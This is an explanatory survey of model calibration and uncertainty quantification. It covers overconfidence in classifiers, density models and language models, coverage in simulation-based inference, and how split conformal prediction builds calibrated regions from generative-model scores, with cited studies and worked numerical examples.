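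The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, where its accuracy was about 91%. Its average confidence on house numbers was 0.800, which is far too high because none of the ten labels is correct. But the classifier was less confident on house numbers than on familiar images, whereas density models assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs. Using low confidence to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.083 for Glow's likelihood. Confidence was still a poor detector, because a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of house numbers.

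High $p(x)$ on strange inputs and overconfident $p(y \mid x)$ are therefore different failures, and the first does not prove the second. For example, one could combine Glow's density with a classifier that gives every label a probability of 10% unless the image shows an animal or a vehicle. This model would assign inflated densities to house numbers without making confident predictions about them. Overconfidence also does not require strange inputs, since ResNet-110 was overconfident on test images from its own training distribution. Inputs alone are enough to detect inflated densities for unfamiliar images, but checking the calibration of $p(y \mid x)$ also requires outcomes.

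### Calibration under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether models that are calibrated on familiar data stay calibrated on altered data. They distorted test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. In a third dataset, of clicks on online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categorical values with random ones. The table gives the calibration error of a plain network, the same network with temperature scaling, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the altered datasets exceeded.

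| Altered data | Plain | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Advertisements, median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Advertisements, upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

Temperature scaling helped on images, but much less as the distortions grew stronger, and it made calibration worse on the advertisements. The constant $T$ corrects the average overconfidence in the held-out data, and there is no reason to expect blurred images to need the same correction. Ensembles did best on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But averaging five Glow models had hardly changed the likelihood gap between photographs and house numbers, another sign that the two failures have different causes.

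Even ensembles are still very overconfident on inputs that belong to no known class. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from short stretches of DNA and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. The best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

### Language models

A language model can state its confidence as text, such as by adding "80%" to its answer. This number may differ from the probability the model assigns to the words of the answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that the two were about equally well calibrated in the three models that allowed the comparison, though the stated number was often slightly better.

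Across 11 models and six sets of questions, the average stated confidence was 88% and the accuracy 79%. Most of the excess confidence was on hard questions. To vary the difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues had the models predict the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and state the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They computed the true probabilities from United States life tables. For the 1-year range, the average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the models were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%. Confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the true probability. Similarly, confidence falls too little when images become blurrier.

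Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, were better calibrated. Their average calibration error on the lifespan questions was 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for the other models. The two groups chose ages almost equally well, so the difference lies in the probabilities they stated. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the second group also included smaller and older models.

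However, a low calibration error is not enough. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an error of zero. The Brier score, which avoids this problem, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect a score of 0.1875.

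ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score on 15 models and 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a thin basis for comparison. Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, the score of a model that is always certain and wrong 37% of the time. It was also one of the newest, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

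The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so the ranking partly reflects which models could answer the questions. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy is more informative here. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gap was negative in all four question categories, meaning the model was underconfident, a clear change from the usual overconfidence.

Training can also reduce overconfidence directly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a language model that stated high confidence in most of its wrong answers. Training it with a penalty for confident errors made it uncertain when it was wrong, without reducing its accuracy.

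### Reading a region off a model

Confidence in one answer is of limited use when the outcome is a number or a path. A conditional generative model learns a whole density $\hat p(y \mid x)$, and the obvious 90% prediction region is the smallest set that holds 90% of the model's own probability. This set contains all outcomes whose density exceeds a cut-off:

$$R(x) = \{\,y : \hat p(y \mid x) \ge c(x)\,\}, \qquad \int_{R(x)} \hat p(y \mid x)\,dy = 0.9$$

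Statisticians call it the highest-density region. To find the cut-off $c(x)$, one can draw 1,000 outcomes from the model for the given $x$, compute the density of each, and choose $c(x)$ so that 100 of the densities fall below it. For a Gaussian, the region is the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations. If a pedestrian might turn left or right but is very unlikely to go straight on, the region has two separate pieces. For a classifier, one adds labels in order of decreasing probability until their total probability reaches 90%.

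The region in this construction contains 90% of the probability under the model $\hat p(y \mid x)$. Its real coverage at a given input is the probability that the true distribution $p^*(y \mid x)$ assigns to the same region. The two can differ by as much as the total variation distance between $\hat p$ and $p^*$ at that input, which is unknown.

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's noon temperature as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Its forecasts are right on average, but the real errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, perhaps because the model learned its spread from training days that it had overfitted. The 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.645 degrees. With $Z$ a standard Gaussian variable, its coverage is

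$$P(|2Z| \le 1.645) = P(|Z| \le 0.8225) \approx 0.59$$

The interval misses the temperature on 41% of days instead of 10%, although the weather has not changed since training. The model's 99% interval covers the temperature on only 80% of days. Reaching 90% coverage requires its 99.9% interval, which is plus or minus 3.29 degrees.

The average log-density on new days would not reveal the model's overconfidence by itself. It is $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi) - 2 \approx -2.92$ for this model, but a model with errors of about 4.5 degrees and a predicted standard deviation that matches them gets the same average, and its 90% intervals cover 90%. Telling the two models apart requires counting how often their intervals contain the temperature.

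### Posteriors in simulation-based science

Scientists often have a simulator that turns parameters $\theta$, such as the masses of two colliding black holes, into data $x$, such as the signal at a detector. They want to infer $\theta$ from $x$, but the simulator can't readily compute the likelihood $p(x \mid \theta)$. Neural posterior estimation therefore trains a normalizing flow on simulated pairs $(\theta, x)$ to output the posterior $p(\theta \mid x)$, which is a predictive distribution with the parameters as the outcome. Researchers then report the posterior's highest-density region.

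Simulation-based inference is a good setting for measuring coverage because the true parameters of every simulated case are known. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested neural posterior estimation and several other algorithms on seven problems, including gravitational waves and the spread of an infection, with 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Every algorithm produced regions with too little coverage on at least one problem. The shortfall tended to be larger with few simulations, but using many did not guarantee enough coverage.

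Overconfidence was especially pronounced in methods that concentrate on a single observation. Some of these methods work in rounds, each simulating mainly from parameter values that looked plausible after the previous round. Hermans and colleagues suggest that if an early round wrongly excludes some values, later rounds produce no data that could restore them.

Hermans and colleagues regard a region that is too small as much worse than one that is too large, because it can rule out the true value and send research in the wrong direction. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which restates the study, argues that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic goal than obtaining a perfect posterior.

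Ensembles of five networks had consistently higher coverage than single networks, but some ensembles were still overconfident. As another remedy, Hermans and colleagues mention measuring coverage on held-out simulations and using whichever nominal level achieves the target, as with the 99.9% interval for temperatures. Conformal prediction makes this kind of correction with a guarantee for finite samples.

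Coverage can be correct on average but far off for particular parameter values. Suppose a star's brightness $\theta$ follows a standard Gaussian in the population, and a telescope measures it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The exact posterior is a Gaussian centred on half the measured value, because extreme measurements are more likely to be partly noise. Its 90% interval covers 90% of stars overall, but it covers 98% of those with $\theta = 0$ and only 25% of those with $\theta = 3$. An astronomer who observes only stars as bright as $\theta = 3$ therefore gets 25% coverage, even though the posterior is exact for the population.

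Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, measured overconfidence under distribution shift in astronomy. They trained a generative model on simulated gamma rays from the Crab Nebula to infer each ray's energy and direction from the particles reaching the ground. The model's 90% regions contained the true values for 86% of rays from the Crab Nebula, 81% from the galaxy Markarian 421, and 73% from a hypothetical dark matter source, which emits more of the high-energy rays that were rare in training. In another experiment, they trained a model mostly on giant stars. Its 90% regions had almost no chance of containing the true properties of a star like the Sun.

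Their remedy, Frequentist-Bayes, keeps the model but replaces the cut-off. It uses calibration data with known parameters to learn a separate cut-off $c_\theta$ for each parameter value, chosen so that

$$P\big(\hat p(\theta \mid X) \le c_\theta \mid \theta\big) = 0.1$$

The region for new data $x$ then contains every $\theta$ with $\hat p(\theta \mid x) > c_\theta$. For any true $\theta$, the region contains $\theta$ for 90% of the data that $\theta$ could produce. Coverage therefore doesn't depend on how common each $\theta$ is, so the method still works under label shift. In the experiments, it brought coverage close to 90% for all three gamma-ray sources and for the stars.

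The cut-offs are estimates, so the guarantee is exact only in the limit of infinite calibration data. These data must also follow the same $p(x \mid \theta)$ as the new cases and include all the parameter values of interest. In the experiment with stars, Carzon and colleagues met this condition by calibrating on labelled stars of the kinds missing from the training data. They had withheld these stars to stand in for a follow-up survey, without which an astronomer could not have made the correction.

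## How split conformal prediction calibrates a region

Split conformal prediction learns one cut-off for all cases, whereas Frequentist-Bayes learns many. It guarantees only marginal coverage, but the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. Papadopoulos and others introduced the split version in 2002, calling it inductive conformal prediction.

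### The algorithm

Suppose we have $n$ calibration cases $(X_i, Y_i)$ and a new input $X_{n+1}$ whose outcome the region should contain with probability $1-\alpha$.

1. Train a model on the training data and use it to define a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, which is larger the worse the outcome $y$ fits the model's prediction for $x$.
2. Compute the score $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$ of every calibration case.
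3. Sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ exceeds $n$, set $\hat q$ to infinity.
4. For the new input, keep every outcome whose score is no larger than $\hat q$:

$$C(X_{n+1}) = \{\,y : s(X_{n+1}, y) \le \hat q\,\}$$

If the outcome is a number, a simple score is the absolute error $|y - \hat f(x)|$ of the model's prediction $\hat f(x)$, and the region is the interval $\hat f(x) \pm \hat q$. For a classifier, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses one minus the label's predicted probability as the score. If $\hat q$ is 0.7, the region contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A smudged digit with probability 0.5 on 4 and 0.45 on 9 then gets the region "4 or 9". If the classifier spreads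 its probability evenly over all ten digits, each gets 0.1 and the region is empty. An empty region never contains the true label, and it counts towards the error rate like any other miss.

### The rank argument

The new case has a score $S_{n+1} = s(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1})$, which is unknown until the outcome is observed. The last step of the algorithm defines the region so that it contains the true outcome exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$.

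We rank all $n+1$ scores from smallest to largest, assuming for now that there are no ties. If the new score has rank $k$ or lower, at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below it, so the $k$-th smallest calibration score lies above it and the region contains the outcome. If the new score has rank $k+1$ or higher, at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it, so the region does not contain the outcome.

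This is where exchangeability comes in. It makes the new case equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks, so

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) = \frac{k}{n+1}$$

Rounding up adds less than 1 to $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, which gives both bounds:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Ties can only raise coverage, so the lower bound always holds. The upper bound requires scores that are almost surely distinct, as continuous scores usually are. With a constant score, for example, every outcome ties with the cut-off, so the region contains them all and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage exceeds the upper bound by at most the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score.

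The extra 1 in $n+1$ matters when the calibration set is small. With ten calibration cases, the ninth smallest score covers 90% of those cases, but it covers a new case with probability only 9/11, or 82%. The algorithm takes the tenth instead, which gives 10/11, or 91%. With eight cases, $k$ is 9 but there is no ninth score, so the cut-off is infinite and the region contains every possible outcome. A useful 99% region needs at least 99 calibration cases.

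This argument doesn't assume that the model is accurate. The model matters only through $s$, which can be any function chosen without looking at the calibration cases. The training data can therefore come from a different distribution than the calibration and test cases. For a vision model trained on daytime images, the guarantee holds at night if the calibration images also show night scenes. The proof fails if they show daytime scenes, because the new score may not be equally likely to have every rank.

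The condition that $s$ does not depend on the calibration cases is easy to break by accident. A network that has memorised its training data makes almost no errors on them, so calibrating on those data would give intervals with almost no width. An engineer who compares two models on the calibration set and then calibrates the better one on the same set also loses the guarantee, because the chosen model's errors on that set may be small partly by luck.

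Holding out data for calibration leaves less for training. Full conformal prediction, the original method, uses all the data for both, but it requires retraining the model for every candidate outcome, which is rarely practical for a deep network.

### Coverage with one calibration set

With $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $k = 0.9 \times 100 = 90$, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. The bounds put coverage between 0.90 and 0.91. Without ties, coverage is exactly 0.90 because $0.9 \times 100$ is a whole number and needs no rounding.

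This figure is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. A user normally has only one calibration set, and if its errors happen to be unusually small, the regions for all later cases will be too small.

For independent draws with continuous scores, we can calculate how much coverage varies for this reason. Replace each score by its percentile in the distribution that the scores come from. These percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and the percentile of the cut-off is the coverage it achieves. Coverage therefore behaves like the 90th smallest of 99 uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

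$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k) = \text{Beta}(90, 10)$$

The coverage has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/101}$, or about 0.03, across calibration sets of this size. About 91% of these sets give coverage between 85% and 95%, and 6% give less than 85%. Coverage is below the nominal 90% for 46% of them.

The standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration cases. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) suggests 1,000 cases as a rule of thumb for a 90% target, since coverage is then between 88% and 92% for about 96% of calibration sets.

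A user who cannot collect that many can choose a higher cut-off. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 99 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, this guarantees only 78% coverage. The bound is crude, and the exact Beta distribution gives about 85%. Using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th raises average coverage to 95% and leaves only a 2.5% chance that coverage is below 90%. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) argue for guarantees about the single predictor a user actually has. They focus on engineering, where a designer may need error estimates for each part of an aircraft but have little data for some parts.

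Testing the regions on new cases adds more variation. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact distribution of the coverage measured on a finite batch. With 99 calibration cases and 100 test cases, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.042, so a result of 85% is only weak evidence that something is wrong.

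A guarantee on average coverage does not by itself prevent some datasets from giving coverage far below the target. Full conformal prediction has the same lower bound on average coverage, but Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which, at a 90% target, close to 10% of large datasets lead to regions that never contain the truth. They do not expect this to happen with commonly used scores. For split conformal prediction with independent data, the Beta distribution rules it out for any score.

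### Recalibrating the temperature forecast

The overconfident temperature model predicted a standard deviation of 1 degree when the true value was 2, so its 90% interval of ±1.645 degrees covered the temperature on only 59% of days.

If the score is the absolute error, 90% of the scores in a large calibration set are smaller than about $2 \times 1.645 = 3.29$ degrees, so the calibrated interval is the forecast plus or minus 3.29 degrees. It covers 90% of new days if they are exchangeable with the calibration days. The model is unchanged and still assigns this interval a probability of 99.9%. A score based on the model's density would give the same interval, because only the order of the scores matters and larger errors have lower densities.

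With only 99 calibration days, the interval would vary noticeably from one calibration set to another. One set might give an interval of ±2.88 degrees, which covers 85% of outcomes, and another might give ±3.92 degrees, which covers 95%.

The same guarantee holds for a much worse model. Suppose noon temperatures over the year follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, and someone forecasts the yearly average every day. The calibrated interval is then about ±13.2 degrees, which contains the temperature on 90% of days but is too wide to help much in deciding what to wear. Angelopoulos and Bates consider scores that are random noise. A classifier's region is then a random selection of labels, which for ten digits and a 90% target contains nine of them on average. The upper bound on coverage does not prevent such large regions, because it limits how often regions contain the truth,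 not their size.

Another problem with the yearly-average forecast is that it misses only on the coldest and hottest days of the year, when people may most want a warning.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Good forecasts can have uneven coverage too. Suppose the temperature errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree on the 80% of days when the weather is settled and 4 degrees on the other 20%. The overall standard deviation is still 2 degrees. A single cut-off on the absolute error now gives an interval of ±2.82 degrees, which contains the actual temperature on 99.5% of settled days but only 52% of unsettled ones, averaging the guaranteed 90%.

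Vovk measured such a difference on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 ordinary and spam emails. He used 999 messages for calibration and 1,000 for testing, aimed for a 5% error rate, and repeated the experiment with eight random splits. He then gave each label its own cut-off. To decide whether "spam" belongs in a region, he compared its score only with the scores of calibration messages that really are spam.

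| Messages | Errors, one cut-off | Errors, a cut-off per label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |

With one cut-off, the regions missed the true label for spam about two and a half times as often as for email. Separate cut-offs removed nearly all of the difference. The overall error rate of 5.75% is somewhat above the target, but Vovk notes that other random splits usually gave fewer errors.

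Choosing the smallest possible regions can make coverage more uneven. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) considers an input and an outcome that are independent standard Gaussians. The input doesn't help predict the outcome, so a sensible 90% interval is ±1.645 everywhere. But the smallest set that holds 90% of the joint distribution is a disc of radius 2.15 around the origin. If we use the slice of this disc at each input as the region, coverage is 97% at an input of 0 and 56% at an input of 2. The region is empty for inputs beyond ±2.15, so coverage is zero for the rarest 3% of inputs.

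### Coverage at every input

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that even with 90% coverage on average, everyone under 25 might get a wrong prediction. A patient would like the 90% to apply to people like them, which requires conditional coverage. Vovk, as well as Lei and Wasserman, proved that when inputs are continuous, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for all distributions with finite data unless its regions are practically useless.

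Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Let $P$ be the true distribution, and suppose that no single input has positive probability, as with exact measurements. For any input $x$ and any outcome $y$, however implausible, let $P'$ be the distribution that draws a case from $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise produces the pair $(x,y)$. Under $P'$, the input $x$ always has the outcome $y$. A method with guaranteed conditional coverage must therefore include $y$ in its region at $x$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ when its data come from $P'$.

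But $n$ cases from $P'$ look just like $n$ cases from $P$ unless the special pair turns up, which has a probability of at most $n\varepsilon$. When the data come from $P$, the method must therefore still satisfy

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha-n\varepsilon$$

With 1,000 cases, a 90% target and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, the lower bound on the probability is 89.9%. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the probability must be at least $1-\alpha$.

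The outcome $y$ was arbitrary, so the region must include every outcome with at least this probability. For a numerical outcome, the region then has infinite expected length, and for ten possible labels, it contains at least nine on average. Including every outcome 90% of the time and none the other 10% would do as well without any data. The result applies to every distribution with continuous inputs, including smooth and well-behaved ones, because the method cannot rule out a spike between the observed inputs.

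Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A trivial solution is to aim for marginal coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$. Even if all the misses fall in one subgroup of share $\delta$, its error rate is then at most $\alpha$. To guarantee 90% coverage in every subgroup containing at least a tenth of the days, the temperature forecaster with Gaussian errors would need a 99% interval, or ±5.15 degrees instead of ±3.29. They prove that no method can achieve an essentially shorter average length than this kind of solution if it must work for every possible subgroup and every distribution.

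The demand can be met if the user names a limited number of groups in advance. Calibrating each group separately gives every group its own guarantee, by the same rank argument. In the weather example, the intervals would be about ±1.645 degrees on settled days and ±6.58 on unsettled ones, if a forecaster can tell in the morning which kind of day it is. Each group needs enough calibration cases, and Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues use the largest cut-off among the sufficiently common groups that contain the input.

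Recent work also replaces groups with weights. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes the condition

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\big] = 0$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the region contains the outcome and 0 otherwise, and $h$ is a weighting function. If $h$ is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, this is coverage of $1-\alpha$ within the group. A smooth $h$ can give more weight to inputs near a point of interest without drawing a sharp boundary. Requiring the condition for every $h$ would bring back the impossible demand, so the user has to limit the choice.

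Lei and Wasserman show that, under the stronger assumption of a sufficiently smooth distribution, calibrating within small cells of similar inputs brings coverage close to the target at every input as the data grow. With finite data, coverage at each input depends heavily on the score. If the weather model's predicted standard deviations are 0.5 degrees on settled days and 2 degrees on unsettled days, it is overconfident by the same factor on both. Dividing each error by the predicted standard deviation before calibrating then gives 90% coverage on both kinds of day with a single cut-off. If the model is overconfident only on unsettled days, a single cut-off cannot give 90% coverage on both.

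## Building calibrated regions from generative models

A taxi passenger in New York might be going to downtown Manhattan, LaGuardia airport or JFK airport. The average destination lies between them, and a calibrated circle around it would have to cover much of the city to reach all three. Split conformal prediction gives the same coverage guarantee for any nonconformity score, so we can look for scores that give smaller regions with more sensible shapes. Conditional generative models offer several such scores, because they can sample plausible outcomes and some can also compute densities or map an outcome to noise.

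### Thresholding the density

The most direct score is the negative of the model's conditional density, $s(x,y) = -\hat p(y \mid x)$. The region is then

$$C(x) = \{\,y : \hat p(y \mid x) \ge t\,\}$$

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, $t$ is the 90th highest density that the model assigned to a true outcome. The resulting region resembles the model's own highest-density region, but its threshold comes from the calibration cases. The region can have any shape and consist of several pieces.

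*Conformalised Conditional Normalising Flows for Joint Prediction Regions in time series* (English and Lippert, 2024) used this score with a normalizing flow that forecasts many steps at once. In two datasets of simulated particle movements, the flow predicted two coordinates at each of the next 24 steps, so each outcome was a point in 48 dimensions. In a third dataset, it predicted daily COVID-19 cases in the United Kingdom for ten days. The table gives the coverage of 90% regions.

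| Method | Particles, less noise | Particles, more noise | COVID-19 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow density | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| CopulaCPTS | 86% | 86% | 78% |
| CRNN | 99% | 93% | 87% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79% | 43% | 0% |

Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a network on each run and treats the spread of the results as the uncertainty. It has no calibration step, and on the COVID-19 data its regions never contained the true outcome. The other three methods are conformal. Coverage near 90% is weak evidence for the density score in particular, because any conformal score has the same guarantee. The density score is supposed to give smaller regions, but English and Lippert measured only coverage. They also note a lack of standard time series with several likely futures.

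Checking whether one outcome belongs to the region takes a single density evaluation. Drawing the region is much harder because it requires searching the space of outcomes for points above the threshold. For the particle forecasts, a grid with only ten values per coordinate would have $10^{48}$ points. Random sampling is an alternative, but it also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

The score also works when there is no input to condition on. Araz and Spannowsky (2025), in *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, applied it to a flow that models five properties of particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. They computed $-\log \hat p(x)$ for 500 calibration events and set a threshold so that a new real event falls inside the region with a chosen probability. As a check, they generated 20,000 events from the flow, and the share inside the region was close to the chosen probability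 at every level.

Araz and Spannowsky take this as confirmation that the calibration works regardless of the flow's accuracy, but it is better evidence that this flow fits well, as two standard goodness-of-fit tests had also suggested. The guarantee is for real events, and generated events need not have the same coverage unless the flow is accurate. An overconfident flow would generate too many events with high densities, so too many would fall inside the region. At very high momenta, where events are rare, coverage at the 90% level was too low, though the estimate there is imprecise.

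### Why an overconfident density still works

The region depends on how the model ranks outcomes, and overconfidence need not change the ranking. Suppose the model's density is a sharpened version of the true one:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{p^*(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the total probability equal to one. For a Gaussian, $\beta = 4$ halves the standard deviation. At any single input, sharpening leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged, so the best candidates still enter the region first. A model of CIFAR-10 makes a more serious error when it assigns high densities to house numbers, because it puts the images in the wrong order and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

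Across different inputs, however, $Z(x)$ can change the order of outcomes, and a single threshold can give uneven coverage even if the density is exactly right. In the weather example, forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree on the 80% of days that are settled and 4 degrees on the rest. The density on unsettled days is low everywhere, so fewer outcomes have a density above the threshold. The table assumes Gaussian errors and a very large calibration set.

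| Score | Coverage, settled days | Coverage, unsettled days | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 99.5% | 52% | 5.64° |
| Density, correct model | 95% | 70% | 4.80° |
| Density, half the true spread | 91% | 86% | 5.08° |
| Density rank, either model | 90% | 90% | 5.26° |

The correct density gives the smallest average width, but it does so by shortening the intervals on unsettled days, when each extra degree of width adds little coverage. The overconfident model happens to have more even coverage, though its intervals are wider on average. In a simulation from *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025), the density at one input never reached the thresholds for 20% and 40% coverage, so both regions were empty there.

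The last row of the table uses a score that compares each outcome only with others at the same input. It is the probability, under the model, of an outcome at least as dense as $y$:

$$s(x,y) = P\big(\hat p(\hat Y \mid x) \ge \hat p(y \mid x)\big), \qquad \hat Y \sim \hat p(\cdot \mid x)$$

If the model is correct, this score is uniform between 0 and 1 at every input, so a single cut-off gives 90% coverage everywhere. If the model is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, the scores are not uniform but still have the same distribution at every input, so a single cut-off still gives 90% coverage everywhere. Dheur and colleagues show that any score can be converted in this way by ranking it among the scores of the model's own samples.

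An overconfident model can serve as a score, but only if we draw enough samples to rank the outcomes in its tails. Suppose the model's standard deviation is half the true one and we draw 100 outcomes per case. About 18% of true outcomes are then less dense than all 100 draws, so they tie at the maximum score of 1. Since this is more than 10%, the 90% cut-off is also 1, and the region contains every possible outcome. With 1,000 draws, the share of ties falls to about 9%, and the region becomes finite.

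### Distance to generated samples

For models without a usable density, such as generative adversarial networks, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples*, score an outcome by its distance to the nearest of $K$ generated ones:

$$s(x,y) = \min_{1\le k\le K} \lVert y - \hat y_k \rVert, \qquad \hat y_k \sim \hat p(\cdot \mid x)$$

The region is a union of $K$ balls, one centred on each sample, and their radius is the calibrated cut-off. If the samples are bunched too tightly, true outcomes lie further from them and the radius grows. The guarantee holds even though the samples are random, because the model generates them in the same way for the calibration cases and the new case.

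More samples give smaller regions, with diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues used 40 samples when the outcome was one number and 1,000 when it was a pair. On nine standard datasets, coverage was 89% or 90%. For bicycle rentals, the average region was 128 long, compared with 404 for conformalized quantile regression, which calibrates an interval between two predicted quantiles. For taxi destinations, the regions had less than half the area of the smallest rectangles from rival methods. Discarding the samples with the lowest density made the regions smaller still, with an average length of 103 for bicycle rentals, but this requires a model with a density.

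All balls have the same radius, which tends to be too large for easy cases and too small for hard ones. On two datasets of Facebook comments, coverage in approximately the worst slice of the inputs was 82%, compared with 88% and 89% for quantile regression, so the regions were smaller partly because they covered hard cases less often. Dheur and colleagues adapt the radius to each input by using a second batch of samples. They rank the distance from $y$ to the first batch among the distances from the second batch to the first.

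### Distance in a flow's latent space

A flow's log-density is the sum of a latent term and a volume term. Fang, Tan and Huang (2025), in *CONTRA*, keep only the first. If $\hat f(y;x)$ is the noise that corresponds to outcome $y$, the score is its distance from the origin:

$$s(x,y) = \lVert \hat f(y;x) \rVert$$

The calibration cases determine a radius $\hat r$, and the flow maps the ball of that radius back to a region of outcomes. For outcomes with two coordinates, an exact flow would need a radius of 2.15 for 90% coverage. An overconfident flow maps true outcomes further from the origin, so the calibrated radius is larger.

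The region is connected because the ball is connected and the map is continuous. The surface of the ball maps to the boundary of the region, so one can trace the outline by mapping points on the surface, without searching the space of outcomes. The volume has a simple form as well, given in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026):

$$\mathrm{Vol}\,C(x) = V_d(\hat r)\;\mathbb{E}\,\big|\det J(Z;x)\big|$$

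Here $V_d(\hat r)$ is the volume of the ball in $d$ dimensions, $Z$ is a random point in it, and the determinant measures how much the flow stretches space around $Z$ when mapping back to the outcomes.

On simulated data from a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture, CONTRA's regions had an average area of 64.9, compared with 71.3 for the union of balls and between 110 and 135 for rectangles and ellipses. On a simulated spiral, the union of balls was slightly smaller than CONTRA's regions. CONTRA had the smallest regions on four of six real datasets. Its advantage was largest for predictions of river flow at four sites, where its regions had about half the volume of the union of balls and a twentieth the volume of the best box. On a dataset about buildings' energy use, all eight methods had coverage between 84% and 88%, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the small samples of 154 cases each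 for calibration and testing.

Dheur and colleagues independently proposed the same score but describe its regions as small but "not smaller than density-based methods". In theory, this holds for a perfect model, because thresholding the true density gives the smallest regions for a given coverage. The latent score is attractive because the noise under an exact flow has the same distribution at every input, so coverage is the same on settled and unsettled days. The density rank also achieves this, but it needs extra samples.

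### Denoising errors and clusters

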